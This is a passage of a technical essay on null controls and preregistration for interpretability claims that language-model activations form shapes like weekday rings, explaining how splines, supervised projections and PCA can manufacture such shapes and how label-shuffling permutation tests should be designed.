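# Null controls and preregistration for claims about the shape of learned representations

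## Shapes in model activations and the claims made about them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. It computes many intermediate numbers along the way. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what these numbers encode, and have reported that the numbers for related words form recognisable shapes: the days of the week and the months of the year lie on rings, the years of the twentieth century along a curve, and colours around something close to the colour wheel. If these reports are right, a person can learn part of a concept's structure from the numbers inside the network, and perhaps change the network's behaviour by moving those numbers along the shape.

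Shapes are easy to find by accident. Activations are points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which nobody can see directly, and every method for reducing that space to a picture involves choices. Null controls repeat an analysis on data that lack the claimed structure, to see how often the shape still appears. Preregistration means making a dated record of the hypotheses, analyses and decision rules before seeing the results. Neither is much use until one knows exactly what is being claimed, and working that out takes some care when the claim is about shapes in activations.

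### Activations and how researchers look at them

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it computes a vector of numbers, and this vector is the activation. In Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, an activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 activations. Every layer adds something to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as

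*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where *h*(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, the attention term brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP term (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position on its own. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation on the word "Monday" therefore holds whatever the network has computed about that position so far, and its being a weekday is only one ingredient. Nor does any operation in the network single out the individual axes of the residual stream. A concept can lie along any direction at all, and the researcher has to choose where to look.

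Researchers usually choose which directions to plot with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average from a set of activations and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the activations along two of these directions, called components, gives a flat picture. PCA ranks components by variance, regardless of what they represent, so the interesting picture may appear in the plane of the second and third components, or the third and fourth, and somebody has to pick the plane.

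A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of vectors, usually many more than the activation has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation *x* as a weighted sum of a few of them. An encoder computes the weights *z*, setting negative ones to zero. Training minimises the squared error ‖*x* − *Dz*‖², where the columns of *D* are the dictionary vectors, plus a penalty that grows with the number of active weights. The method is motivated by the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a single direction in activation space and is present to a greater or lesser degree. The first reports of rings in large language models attracted much attention because a ring does not fit on a single direction.

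### Manifolds, charts, clusters and steering

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each of its points. A circle is a manifold because any short stretch of it resembles a piece of a line, but a figure-eight is not, because it crosses itself. Interpretability researchers use the word more loosely, for a curved, low-dimensional set near which activations seem to lie. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the word "partly convention" and "partly hope", and treat whether real activations meet the strict definition as an open problem.

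A chart is a map between a manifold and a few coordinates. For a ring of weekdays, the natural coordinate is an angle, with Monday at 0°, Tuesday at 51.4°, and so on in steps of a seventh of the circle. In practice, researchers have to fit the chart to activations. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked a model questions about weekdays, averaged the activations for each correct answer, reduced them to 64 dimensions by PCA and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, so that each position on the curve corresponds to an activation. A different layer, subspace or set of labels would have given a different curve, so "chart" here means the fitted map together with the choices that define it.

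Topology concerns the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as its number of pieces and loops. Geometry concerns distances, angles and curvature. A circle and a crumpled rubber band have the same topology but very different geometry. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, show that if the values of a concept correspond continuously and one-to-one with the directions that represent them, then, given a mild technical condition, the two have the same topology. An interval of values gives a curve, a circle of values gives a loop, and *m* separate values give *m* separate points.

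Seven weekday names, treated as separate values, require only seven points, while a loop also requires values in between. Modell and colleagues replotted the weekday activations of Mistral 7B in three dimensions and found that the apparent circle weaves up and down along the third component, which a two-dimensional plot hides. The activations may still form a loop, but not a literal circle, so a claim about topology needs a statistic that ignores bending. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, Modell and colleagues measured each point's position by hopping between near neighbours along the curve. The resulting order agreed with the calendar at a Kendall rank correlation of 0.97 (1 would be perfect agreement).

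A cluster is a group of activations that are closer to one another than to the rest, by some stated measure. In a plot, seven tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon can look much like an evenly filled ring, especially if someone has drawn a curve through the averages, but the two shapes support different claims.

Steering means changing an activation partway through the computation and observing the effect on the output. Linear steering moves the activation along the straight line between two points, such as the average activations for Tuesday and Friday. Another method is to change the coordinate and use the chart to compute the activation, so that the path follows the curve through Wednesday and Thursday. Results from this second method depend on the chart as well as the network.

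### The discovery of the weekday ring

In the standard example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for concepts that need more than one direction. They started from a sparse autoencoder for layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with roughly 25,000 dictionary elements. If a concept occupies a circle, they reasoned, two elements could span the plane, but both would have to be active on nearly every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. They expected the autoencoder to learn many elements spread around the circle instead, each pointing in nearly the same direction as its neighbours, so that grouping elements by the similarity of their directions would bring the whole circle together.

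Engels and colleagues sorted the elements into 1,000 groups. For each group, they rebuilt the activations from that group's elements alone, skipping tokens on which none of them was active, and projected the result onto pairs of principal components. They inspected about 500 of the groups by eye. Three stood out: the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a ring. The rings appeared mostly on the second and third components. The first component tracked a kind of intensity, which appears as the radius in the flat picture, so they think a cone may describe the whole shape better.

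In Mistral 7B, with 65,536 dictionary elements at layer 8 and a different grouping procedure, they obtained about 2,700 groups, inspected about 2,000, and again found days and months but nothing else as clear. In total, about 2,500 inspected groups yielded five striking pictures. That count is part of the evidence, though it does not discredit the rings, because calendar order is a specific pattern and the weekdays showed it in both models. The search could also miss things. When Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping dictionary elements in a later Llama model, similarity of direction failed to separate the elements for colours, days and temperatures, while statistics on which elements are active together did much better.

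Engels and colleagues picked the rings by eye and also scored all the groups automatically with two indices. The indices measure whether a two-dimensional feature splits into simpler ones. They don't test for circularity, though people often assume they do. A feature can split in two ways. A "location" feature separates into latitude and longitude, which vary more or less independently. A "breed" feature is a mixture of parts that are never active together, because breeds of dog occur one at a time.

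The separability index *S* measures how strongly a feature's two coordinates depend on each other. To compute it, one rotates the plane through 1,000 angles, estimates the mutual information between the coordinates at each angle (how many bits knowing one reveals about the other), and keeps the smallest value. A Gaussian cloud scores zero because some rotation always makes its coordinates independent. The ε-mixture index *M* is used to detect mixtures. It is the largest share of points that lie near a single line, within ε = 0.1 times the points' root-mean-square distance from that line. A feature that resists splitting has a high *S* and a low *M*, so Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 groups by *S* × (1 − *M*), averaging each index over several planes. Weekdays came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. With another way of combining the two indices, they came 8th, 105th and 12th.

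A small calculation shows how little this has to do with roundness. Let the seven days be seven equally common and extremely tight spots.

- On a regular heptagon, the rotation that minimises mutual information lines the spots up in three vertical pairs with one left over. The horizontal coordinate then takes four values, and *S* comes to 1.95 bits.
- Scatter the same seven spots at random, with no three near a common line, and the worst rotation lines up only one pair. *S* is now 2.52 bits.
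- In both arrangements the best band catches two spots of the seven, so *M* = 0.29.

The heptagon scores 1.39 and the random scatter 1.80. Actual scores will differ because real activations are smeared out and the estimate uses a coarse grid. But the definitions don't give a better score for a ring or calendar order, which were found by looking at the pictures.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the models use the rings in their calculations. They wrote prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", combining seven starting days with seven durations to make 49 prompts, and did the same with months to make 144. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, while random guessing would give 7 and 12.

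For the two stronger models, the researchers took the activation at the token naming the day and fitted a linear map from its first five principal components to a unit circle, with each day at its own angle. They then moved the activation to a different day's position on the circle, set everything outside the circle's plane to its average, and ran the rest of the model. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

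### Five meanings of "on a circle"

The sentence "the model represents weekdays on a circle" can mean at least five things, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

1. The points have this arrangement. Measurements on the activations themselves, in a stated layer and subspace, bear on this.
2. The arrangement exceeds what the method gives without structure. The evidence is the same analysis run on a null model, for instance with shuffled labels or matched random data.
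3. The network learned it. One compares the trained network with a random-network baseline, and with whatever simpler methods extract from the same text.
4. Points between the labelled ones also have meaning. This needs inputs whose activations fall in the gaps, and outputs that change there as an intermediate value would require.
5. The network uses it. Here the evidence is steering, with controls, on the particular task in question.

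These claims are easy to conflate, partly because researchers define "feature" differently. The survey by Barez and colleagues requires a feature to be causally relevant to the model's behaviour, so calling the ring a feature in that sense implies that the model uses it. Engels and colleagues define a feature as any function from inputs to vectors, and list as a limitation that their criteria are statistical and involve no intervention.

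There is good evidence that the days of the week are arranged in calendar order. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, computed the average activation for each day in three models and looked for the shortest closed tour through the seven averages, using distances in the full space instead of a chosen plane. For every ring they fitted, the tour followed the calendar. This result concerns only the seven averages, so it would hold even if every other claim on the list were false.

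Whether the network learned the ring depends on what counts as learning. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found a ring of months in simple word embeddings, which are vectors computed only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry by itself produces circular embeddings. Training may therefore produce a ring in a large model that doesn't depend on anything the model works out about calendars.

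Engels and colleagues themselves noted that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with no points between neighbouring corners. They also reported that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the activation towards the neighbouring day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts but still concluded that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

The claim that a model uses a shape is the one most clearly separate from the others. GPT-2 has the ring but cannot do the arithmetic, so it does not use the ring for that task at least. Llama-3.1-8B can do the arithmetic, and in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how it answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model adds six and eight to get fourteen, in the number system it uses for ordinary sums, and only then converts fourteen to February. When they transplanted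 the intermediate result from a month question into a plain addition prompt, the model gave the ordinary sum (sometimes with 100 added) in over 60% of cases and never a month. At the final token, the sum forms around layer 18, but they could not reliably detect a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

This does not contradict the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the ring at the token naming the starting day, in early layers, and in other models. The ring could well carry the day named in the prompt while the addition happens elsewhere and in another form. Feucht and colleagues studied only forward addition in one model, so other networks may divide these tasks differently. But the claim that "the network uses the ring" is incomplete without the layer, the token, and what the ring is used for.

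## How a fitting method can produce a shape by itself

To claim that a ring of weekdays is more than a product of the method, one needs to know what the method produces when there is no ring. For three common ways of drawing such rings, the answer follows from the mathematics, without running a model. One can fit a closed curve through the averages for each day, use the labels to find a projection that puts the days on a circle, or plot the leading principal components and look. Each guarantees some features of the picture and leaves others to the data. (Noise can also contain small loops by chance, and some plotting methods exaggerate the gaps between clusters.)

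### A closed curve through any seven points

Gupta and colleagues drew the weekday ring by fitting a periodic cubic spline through the seven daily averages in calendar order. A cubic spline is a chain of cubic polynomials that join smoothly, and in a periodic one the last piece also joins the first. The coordinate along the curve runs from 0 to 1, with consecutive days 1/7 apart.

Write *c*₁ to *c*₇ for the averages along one dimension of activation space, and *M*₁ to *M*₇ for the second derivatives of the curve at those points. The pieces join smoothly if, for every day *i*,

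*M*(*i*−1) + 4*M*(*i*) + *M*(*i*+1) = 294 × [*c*(*i*−1) − 2*c*(*i*) + *c*(*i*+1)]

where 294 is six divided by the square of the spacing, and the day after Sunday is Monday. These seven equations always have exactly one solution, because the 4 outweighs the two 1s beside it. Doing the same in every dimension gives a smooth closed curve that passes exactly through all seven averages. It makes no difference where the averages are. They could be seven random vectors, or the averages for seven kinds of cheese. Seven points also have 360 possible cyclic orders (7! divided by 7 starting points and 2 directions), and each order has its own closed curve with zero error.

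The curve's closure, smoothness and perfect fit are therefore uninformative. Wurgaft and colleagues used periodic splines for weekdays and months, and splines with free ends for letters and ages, which guaranteed that the first two would appear as loops and the last two as open curves. They had reason to use periodic splines, because the averages for weekdays and months already formed a near-circular loop in the first two principal components. They also took each day's coordinate from its angle in that plane without consulting the calendar, so the order of the days in the ring comes from the activations, although the spline closes the ring.

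Distances along such a curve also depend heavily on how it is constructed. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second closed curve through the model's average output distributions, one for each answer, and found that distances along the two curves correlate at 0.99 for weekdays. They used 91 points, consisting of the seven averages and four interpolated points between each pair of them. They excluded pairs of points on the same path between two averages; including those pairs would have inflated the correlation. But suppose the seven averages were equally far from one another in both spaces, so that neither space contained a ring. Two curves that visited the days in the same order at evenly spaced coordinates would still be almost scaled copies of each other, and the correlation would be close to 1. The 0.99 is therefore weaker evidence for a shared geometry than it appears, though the steering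 experiments provide separate evidence.

The order of the days can be evidence because it could have come out wrong. Averages unrelated to the calendar would pass Gupta and colleagues' shortest-tour check only about once in 360 times. Checking for activations along the stretches between the days can also provide evidence. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) plotted splines of this kind over the activations and found that they passed through sparsely populated regions, with the curve through 22 letters straying further than those for weekdays and months. Gupta and colleagues examined 32,799 excerpts of web text ending in the name of a day. After they removed the shift that each excerpt's wording gives to all seven days alike, the activations scattered around their day's average by about 0.23 of the ring's radius. Neighbouring averages are 0.90 radii apart, so the arcs between them were mostly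 empty.

### A heptagon in any order

In a supervised projection, the researcher supplies the labels and looks for a two-dimensional view of the activations that puts the classes where they are expected to be. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) warns that seeking a view that separates predefined classes may conflict with showing the most prominent structure in the data. The problem is more serious with seven classes and thousands of dimensions, because a projection can then place the class averages in any arrangement.

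Let *c*₁ to *c*₇ now be the seven averages as full vectors of 4,096 numbers. Assume they are affinely independent, meaning that none of the six differences *c*₁ − *c*₇, …, *c*₆ − *c*₇ is a weighted sum of the others. Seven points placed at random in six or more dimensions have this property with probability 1. For any seven targets *t*₁ to *t*₇ in the plane, we want to find an affine map, *Wx* + *b* (a linear map plus a shift), that sends each average to its target.

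1. Make the six differences the columns of a matrix *C*, and make *t*₁ − *t*₇, …, *t*₆ − *t*₇ the columns of a matrix *T*.
2. Since the columns of *C* are linearly independent, the six-by-six matrix *C*ᵀ*C* has an inverse. Define *C*⁺ = (*C*ᵀ*C*)⁻¹*C*ᵀ, so that *C*⁺*C* is the identity matrix.
3. Set *W* = *TC*⁺. Then *WC* = *T*, so *W* sends each difference between averages to the matching difference between targets.
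4. Set *b* = *t*₇ − *Wc*₇. Then *Wc*ᵢ + *b* = *t*ᵢ for all seven days.

The targets can be the corners of a regular heptagon, with the days assigned to them in any of the 5,040 possible ways. Calendar order works, and so does Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday. The roundness, even spacing and order all come from the researcher's choice of targets, and the picture shows only that the seven averages are affinely independent.

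Reducing the activations by PCA first removes this freedom only if it keeps few enough components, and the 64 that Wurgaft and colleagues kept would leave it intact. Once the mean is subtracted, the seven target positions have six degrees of freedom along each axis of the picture, and a least-squares map from *k* components can match *k* of them. Averaged over all assignments of days to corners, the map therefore reproduces *k*/6 of the variance in the targets. Engels and colleagues fitted their circular map from five components, which would give 83% for a random order. They used that map for interventions, but their discovery of the ring does not depend on it, because they had already found the ring without labels. The freedom does matter for supervised multidimensional scaling, which fits a linear map to the distances that a hypothesised shape would have (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues,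 2025, *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*).

With two components, the average falls to a third. An affine map of a plane can only turn, flip, stretch, shear and shift the picture, so it cannot put days scrambled around a heptagon into calendar order. If the days appear in order in a plane chosen without labels, their order is evidence about the activations.

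### Why held-out prompts are not enough

Testing the map on held-out prompts doesn't show that the heptagon is more than overfitting, because those prompts are about the same seven days. A held-out Monday prompt has the activation *c*₁ + *e*, where *e* comes from the rest of the sentence, and the map sends it to *t*₁ + *We*. As long as *We* is small, the point lands near Monday's corner, wherever the researcher decided to put that corner.

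The scatter *We* can be small. Suppose all seven averages are the same distance *s* apart, so there is no ring and no order to find. Suppose also that *e* varies independently in every direction with standard deviation σ, and that the averages are known exactly. For a heptagon of radius 1, *We* then has standard deviation √7 × σ/*s* along each axis of the picture. If *s* is 20σ, this standard deviation is 0.13, and neighbouring corners are 0.87 apart. About 99.9% of new prompts land closest to their own corner, and the map accounts for 96.5% of the variance in the held-out positions. Both figures are the same for all 5,040 assignments.

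Testing on held-out prompts detects a map that has fitted the peculiarities of its training prompts. If *s* were only 2σ, the scatter would be 1.3, wider than the heptagon's radius, and the fit would visibly fail. Passing the test shows that the activations distinguish the seven days, which few people doubted. Kim (2026), in *Stimulus-Driven Leakage in Naturalistic Neuroimaging*, describes a similar problem in brain research, where cross-validation can mislead if the same stimuli appear in both the training and the test data.

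A harder test is to leave out a whole day, fit the map on the other six, and use it to predict the seventh day's position. Infinitely many maps fit six averages perfectly, and standard least-squares software usually returns the one with the smallest weights. When all seven averages are equally far apart, the direction from the centre of the six to the seventh is at right angles to every difference among the six. The map gives that direction no weight, so it places the seventh day at the average of the other six targets. This point is a sixth of a radius from the circle's centre, on the opposite side from the seventh day's target. The error is therefore 7/6 of the radius, compared with one radius for guessing the centre, however the days are assigned to corners.

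Suppose now that each day's average has two parts of equal length. One lies in a plane shared by all the days, where they form a regular heptagon in calendar order, and the other points in a direction unique to that day. With calendar-order targets, the same procedure places the held-out day at exactly the correct angle, 0.65 of the way from the centre to its corner. Without the second part, the day would land on its corner. The other six days can predict the seventh here because the calendar arrangement is in the activations.

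The result of this test is rough, because there are only seven days to leave out and the seven fits share most of their data. Years or ages would allow many more tests. The researcher must also repeat every earlier step, including any PCA, without the held-out day. *Rescaling and other forms of unsupervised preprocessing introduce bias into cross-validation* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that even steps that ignore the labels can bias the estimate when they come before the split.

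### Arches from ordered data

PCA uses no labels, yet it tends to bend ordered data into arches. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) does too. It takes a table of distances and places points in a few dimensions so that the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. Psychologists call this pattern the Guttman effect, and ecologists call it a horseshoe. Ecologists see it when species change gradually with altitude or distance from water.

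In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008), Diaconis, Goel and Holmes explain the effect with votes in the US House of Representatives. They took 669 votes by 401 members in 2005 and measured the distance *d* between two members roughly as the share of votes on which the two disagreed. Because they trusted small distances more than large ones, they replaced *d* with 1 − exp(−*d*), which levels off as *d* grows. Multidimensional scaling in three dimensions then produced two horseshoes, one for each party.

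Their model for a single party puts the members at evenly spaced points *x* on a line from 0 to 1. MDS then looks for functions *f*, one for each axis of the picture, that satisfy

½ ∫ exp(−|*x* − *y*|) *f*(*y*) d*y* = λ*f*(*x*)

apart from a constant that comes from centring the data. The number λ measures how much of the spread that axis captures. Differentiating the left side twice gives the left side back, minus *f*. Substituting λ*f* for the left side therefore gives λ*f*″ = λ*f* − *f*, or

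*f*″ = −*a*²*f*, with *a*² = (1 − λ)/λ.

The solutions are sine and cosine waves, and the ends of the line determine which frequencies fit. The first is sin(3.67(*x* − ½)), which rises nearly all the way from one end to the other. The second is cos(6.39(*x* − ½)), up to a constant, which rises to the middle and then falls. Plotting the second against the first gives a horseshoe, even though the members lie on a straight line.

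The arch bends because the distances level off. With exact distances along the line, classical MDS would have returned a straight line. An arch in a PCA plot of activations, where nobody has altered the distances, therefore reflects a real property of the data, which is that distances between activations grow more slowly than distances between labels. This is true of a great many ordered datasets, so the order along the arch is more informative than the arch. Diaconis and colleagues compared the order of members along their arch with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a lobbying group, gave them for voting liberally, and the two mostly agreed. Likewise, the U shape formed by the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 is not very informative, but the near-perfect calendar order that Modell and colleagues measured shows that the activations change gradually from year to year.

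A random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step, gives an arch too. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyzes walks with far more dimensions than steps, so that the steps are nearly at right angles to one another. PCA depends only on the inner products between positions. The inverse of the table of inner products has 2s on the diagonal and −1s beside them, except at one end. Multiplying by this inverse takes differences of differences, the discrete counterpart of a second derivative, so the solutions are again waves. After *t* of *n* steps, the position along component *k* is proportional to cos(π*kt*/*n*). Component *k*'s share of the variance approaches 6/(π²*k*²), which gives 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three components. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000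 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

On the first two components, this walk traces a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. On the second and third components, it crosses itself and encloses a loop. Engels and colleagues also found their weekday rings mostly on the second and third components, so a walk with seven points is a useful comparison. If each day's average, from Monday to Sunday, is the previous day's average plus an independent step of length 1, at right angles to all the other steps, the first three components hold 63%, 17% and 8% of the variance.

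- On the second and third components, the order around the centre is Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, Friday, Saturday, Monday, Sunday. This is the weekday ring with one pair of neighbours swapped.
- On the first two, the days go around the centre in perfect calendar order, with a gap of 129° between Sunday and Monday but only 17° between Monday and Tuesday. A periodic spline would close the gap.
- In the full space, the shortest closed tour also follows the calendar. It takes six steps of length 1 and a jump of √6 from Sunday back to Monday, 8.4 in total, and every other tour is longer.

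A path that never returns to its start can thus pass the shortest-tour check, because the check tests only the order of the days, not whether the week closes. Closure can be tested by comparing the distance from Sunday to Monday with the distances between other neighbouring days. These distances are equal in a regular ring, but in this walk the one from Sunday to Monday is 2.4 times as long as the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues measured angles of 44° to 60° between adjacent days, near the 51.4° of a regular heptagon. The real weekday averages therefore pass a test that the walk fails, and their closure is not just an artifact of the spline.

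### Waves from smooth data

Neuroscientists have seen the same waves in recordings of brain activity. Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, showed that PCA can return oscillating components for signals that do not oscillate. This can happen whenever the signals vary smoothly or share the same shape with small shifts in time. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, compare the effect to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow waves and discards fast ones. Many different signals have similar slow waves, so their principal components look alike.

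An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how the shifts do it. Let every neuron respond with the same brief bump of activity *z*(*t*), scaled by its own strength *a*ᵢ. All the responses then lie along one direction, and one component describes them completely. If neuron *i* is also out of step by a small time τᵢ, its response is approximately

*a*ᵢ*z*(*t*) + *a*ᵢτᵢ*z*′(*t*)

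and a second component appears, in the shape of the bump's slope. It reflects differences in timing, and the neurons do not encode a second quantity. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* includes a simulation with six such neurons, whose first two components form a horseshoe.

In language models, any ordered label, such as the year or a person's age, can take the place of time. If neighbouring values have similar activations, PCA tends to return a series of slow waves, so a component that rises and falls over the century is not evidence that the model represents anything periodic. These phantom oscillations can be recognised because each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies account for more of the variance.

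A pattern that breaks this sequence needs another explanation. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) uses this argument for networks trained on nuclear physics data. The first two components of the learned vectors for proton numbers separate even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness alone would have put this even-odd pattern in the last component, because alternating at every step is the fastest an ordered sequence can oscillate.

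## Shuffled labels and what each kind of shuffle tests

When a researcher can't derive what a method returns on data without structure, they can measure it by shuffling the labels on the activations and rerunning the whole analysis many times. If a ring appears just as clearly with shuffled weekday labels, it is no evidence about weekdays. Labels can be shuffled in more than one way, and the most obvious way is too weak a test to support a claim about a circle.

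### The permutation test

A permutation test needs a statistic *T*, a number that gets larger the more clearly the data show the claimed pattern. For a ring of weekdays, *T* could be the share of variance that a circular map explains on held-out prompts. The researcher computes *T* with the real labels, and again for each of *B* random shuffles. If *b* of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

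*p* = (1 + *b*) / (*B* + 1)

The test relies on exchangeability, which means that under the null hypothesis every labelling the shuffle can produce was as likely as the real one. The real *T* is then equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 values, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possibilities, which *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) describes as adding the identity to the shuffles. It also means that *p* cannot fall below 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.05 with 19 shuffles and 0.001 with 999.

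Many programs leave out the 1s and report *b*/*B*, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that with 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove a zero. Testing thousands of dictionary elements from a sparse autoencoder raises the same problem.

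Each shuffle must repeat every step of the analysis that uses the labels. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) sorts 75 social roles into five levels, from micro to macro, and looks for a direction in activation space that orders them. With the direction held fixed, 20,000 shuffles gave strong evidence for the order. The evidence was weaker when each shuffle rebuilt the direction from its own labels, because the direction was then fitted to the shuffled labels, as it had been to the real ones.

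Exchangeability also limits which labels one may shuffle. Gupta and colleagues used 140 prompts, made from 20 sentence templates with seven days each. Wording strongly affects the activations for a day. Before Gupta and colleagues removed the shift due to wording in their web text, activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, almost three times as much as afterwards. Prompts from different templates are therefore not interchangeable, and the safer shuffle permutes the seven day names within each template.

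Which labels a control should swap depends on the experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes, which are small models that predict a label from an activation, to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain, so one control shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), where the labels change step by step along a sequence, the control moves whole series of labels from one sequence to another. Probes trained on the moved labels had between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy on a two-way task, while probes trained on the real labels reached at least 99.97%.

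### Shuffling examples or renaming classes

A sample-level shuffle randomly reassigns labels to individual examples. After the 140 weekday prompts are shuffled this way, the 20 prompts labelled "Monday" include about three from each real day, so the seven labels' averages nearly coincide. A class-level shuffle keeps each day's prompts together and exchanges the names, so all the Monday prompts might be labelled "Thursday". This doesn't change the positions of the seven averages.

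The sample-level shuffle tests the null hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the activations. The test will reject this hypothesis if the network merely keeps the seven days apart, in any arrangement. The class-level shuffle assumes that the days differ and tests whether it matters which day is where.

The seven equally distant averages from the heptagon derivation show the difference. They have no ring or order, yet a fitted map put new prompts near their assigned corners and explained 96.5% of the variance. Suppose a researcher uses that percentage as *T* and runs 999 shuffles of each kind.

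- After a sample-level shuffle, the map has nothing to learn, and on held-out prompts it explains none of the variance or does worse than a constant guess. No shuffle comes near 96.5%, so *p* = 1/1000.
- After a class-level shuffle, the map explains 96.5% again, because all 5,040 assignments of days to corners work equally well. Every shuffle ties with the real labels, so *p* = 1000/1000.

A paper that reported only the sample-level result could claim a circle of weekdays at *p* = 0.001 when the data contain no circle. More prompts would not help, because the 140 prompts already allow about 10¹¹² sample-level labellings, and the smallest possible p-value is limited in practice only by how many shuffles the researcher runs. Three seasons would pass just as easily, even though their circle would be trivial, since any three points that are not in a line lie on one.

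### Seven days, twelve months, four seasons

The number of classes is what matters in the class-level shuffle. Suppose *T* depends only on the order of the days around a circle, as the length of a closed tour through their averages does. The 5,040 ways of assigning day names to the averages then produce only the 360 cyclic orders counted earlier (6!/2), each appearing 14 times. If the names are exchangeable, each order is equally likely to be the calendar order, so the shortest tour follows the calendar with probability 1/360, or 0.0028.

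With so few orders, one can check them all instead of sampling at random. The *p*-value is the rank of the calendar tour, counting from the shortest, divided by 360. First place gives 0.0028, and any rank down to 18th gives 0.05 or less. Random shuffles only approximate this. On average, about 2.8 of 999 shuffles will reproduce the calendar order in one of its 14 forms, so a first-place tour gets a *p*-value near 0.004.

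All three models that Gupta and colleagues examined passed this test. Their probabilities can't be multiplied to get one in 47 million, because the models learned from similar text and are not independent tests. A rejection can also have a mundane explanation. If Saturday and Sunday were close together only because people write similar things about them, and the other days fell at random, 120 of the 360 orders would remain possible and the calendar order would come up once in 120 times instead of once in 360. The random walk described earlier also passes this test, although its days never form a closed loop.

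Testing each of Mistral 7B's 32 layers separately raises the smallest possible p-value from 1/360 to 32/360 = 0.089 under the usual Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. A researcher can keep the minimum at 1/360 by combining the layers into one statistic, such as the average length of the calendar tour, and shuffling the day labels the same way in every layer.

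For *n* classes there are (*n* − 1)!/2 orders around a circle. Along a line there are *n*!/2, because only reversal leaves the order unchanged.

| Classes | Orders around a circle | Smallest *p* | Orders along a line | Smallest *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.33 | 12 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.083 | 60 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 60 | 0.017 | 360 | 0.0028 |
| 7 | 360 | 0.0028 | 2,520 | 0.0004 |
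| 12 | 19,958,400 | 0.00000005 | 239,500,800 | 0.000000004 |

A shuffle test of cyclic order needs at least six classes to reach *p* = 0.05. Three classes have only one order around a circle, so the test can never reject the null hypothesis, and four seasons fall in the right order by chance one time in three. Adding data for the same classes does not remove this kind of limit. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) has 210 observations of posts sorted into three age groups, but three labels can be assigned in only six ways, so *p* cannot fall below 1/6.

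Twelve months leave room for mistakes. If one pair of neighbouring months has changed places, the order is still one of only 13 that are within a single such swap of the calendar, and the chance of landing among them is 13 in 19,958,400. For weekdays the same tolerance gives 8 in 360, or 0.022. (The researcher has to decide on the tolerance beforehand.)

One can also shuffle the labels in the prompt. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told models that the only valid order of the days was a scrambled one, and read the activation at the last token of the prompt. They measured the rank correlation between the distances among the seven days' average activations and the number of steps between days around a circle. In Gemma-31B, a Google model, the correlation averaged 0.87 for the imposed order and −0.03 for the calendar order, over ten scrambles. Among all 5,040 orderings, the imposed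 one fitted best. For months, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.05. A fixed arrangement of seven points could not match the changing orders this well, so the order at that token depends on the one given in the prompt. At the token naming the day, the activations still had the calendar order.

### Control tasks

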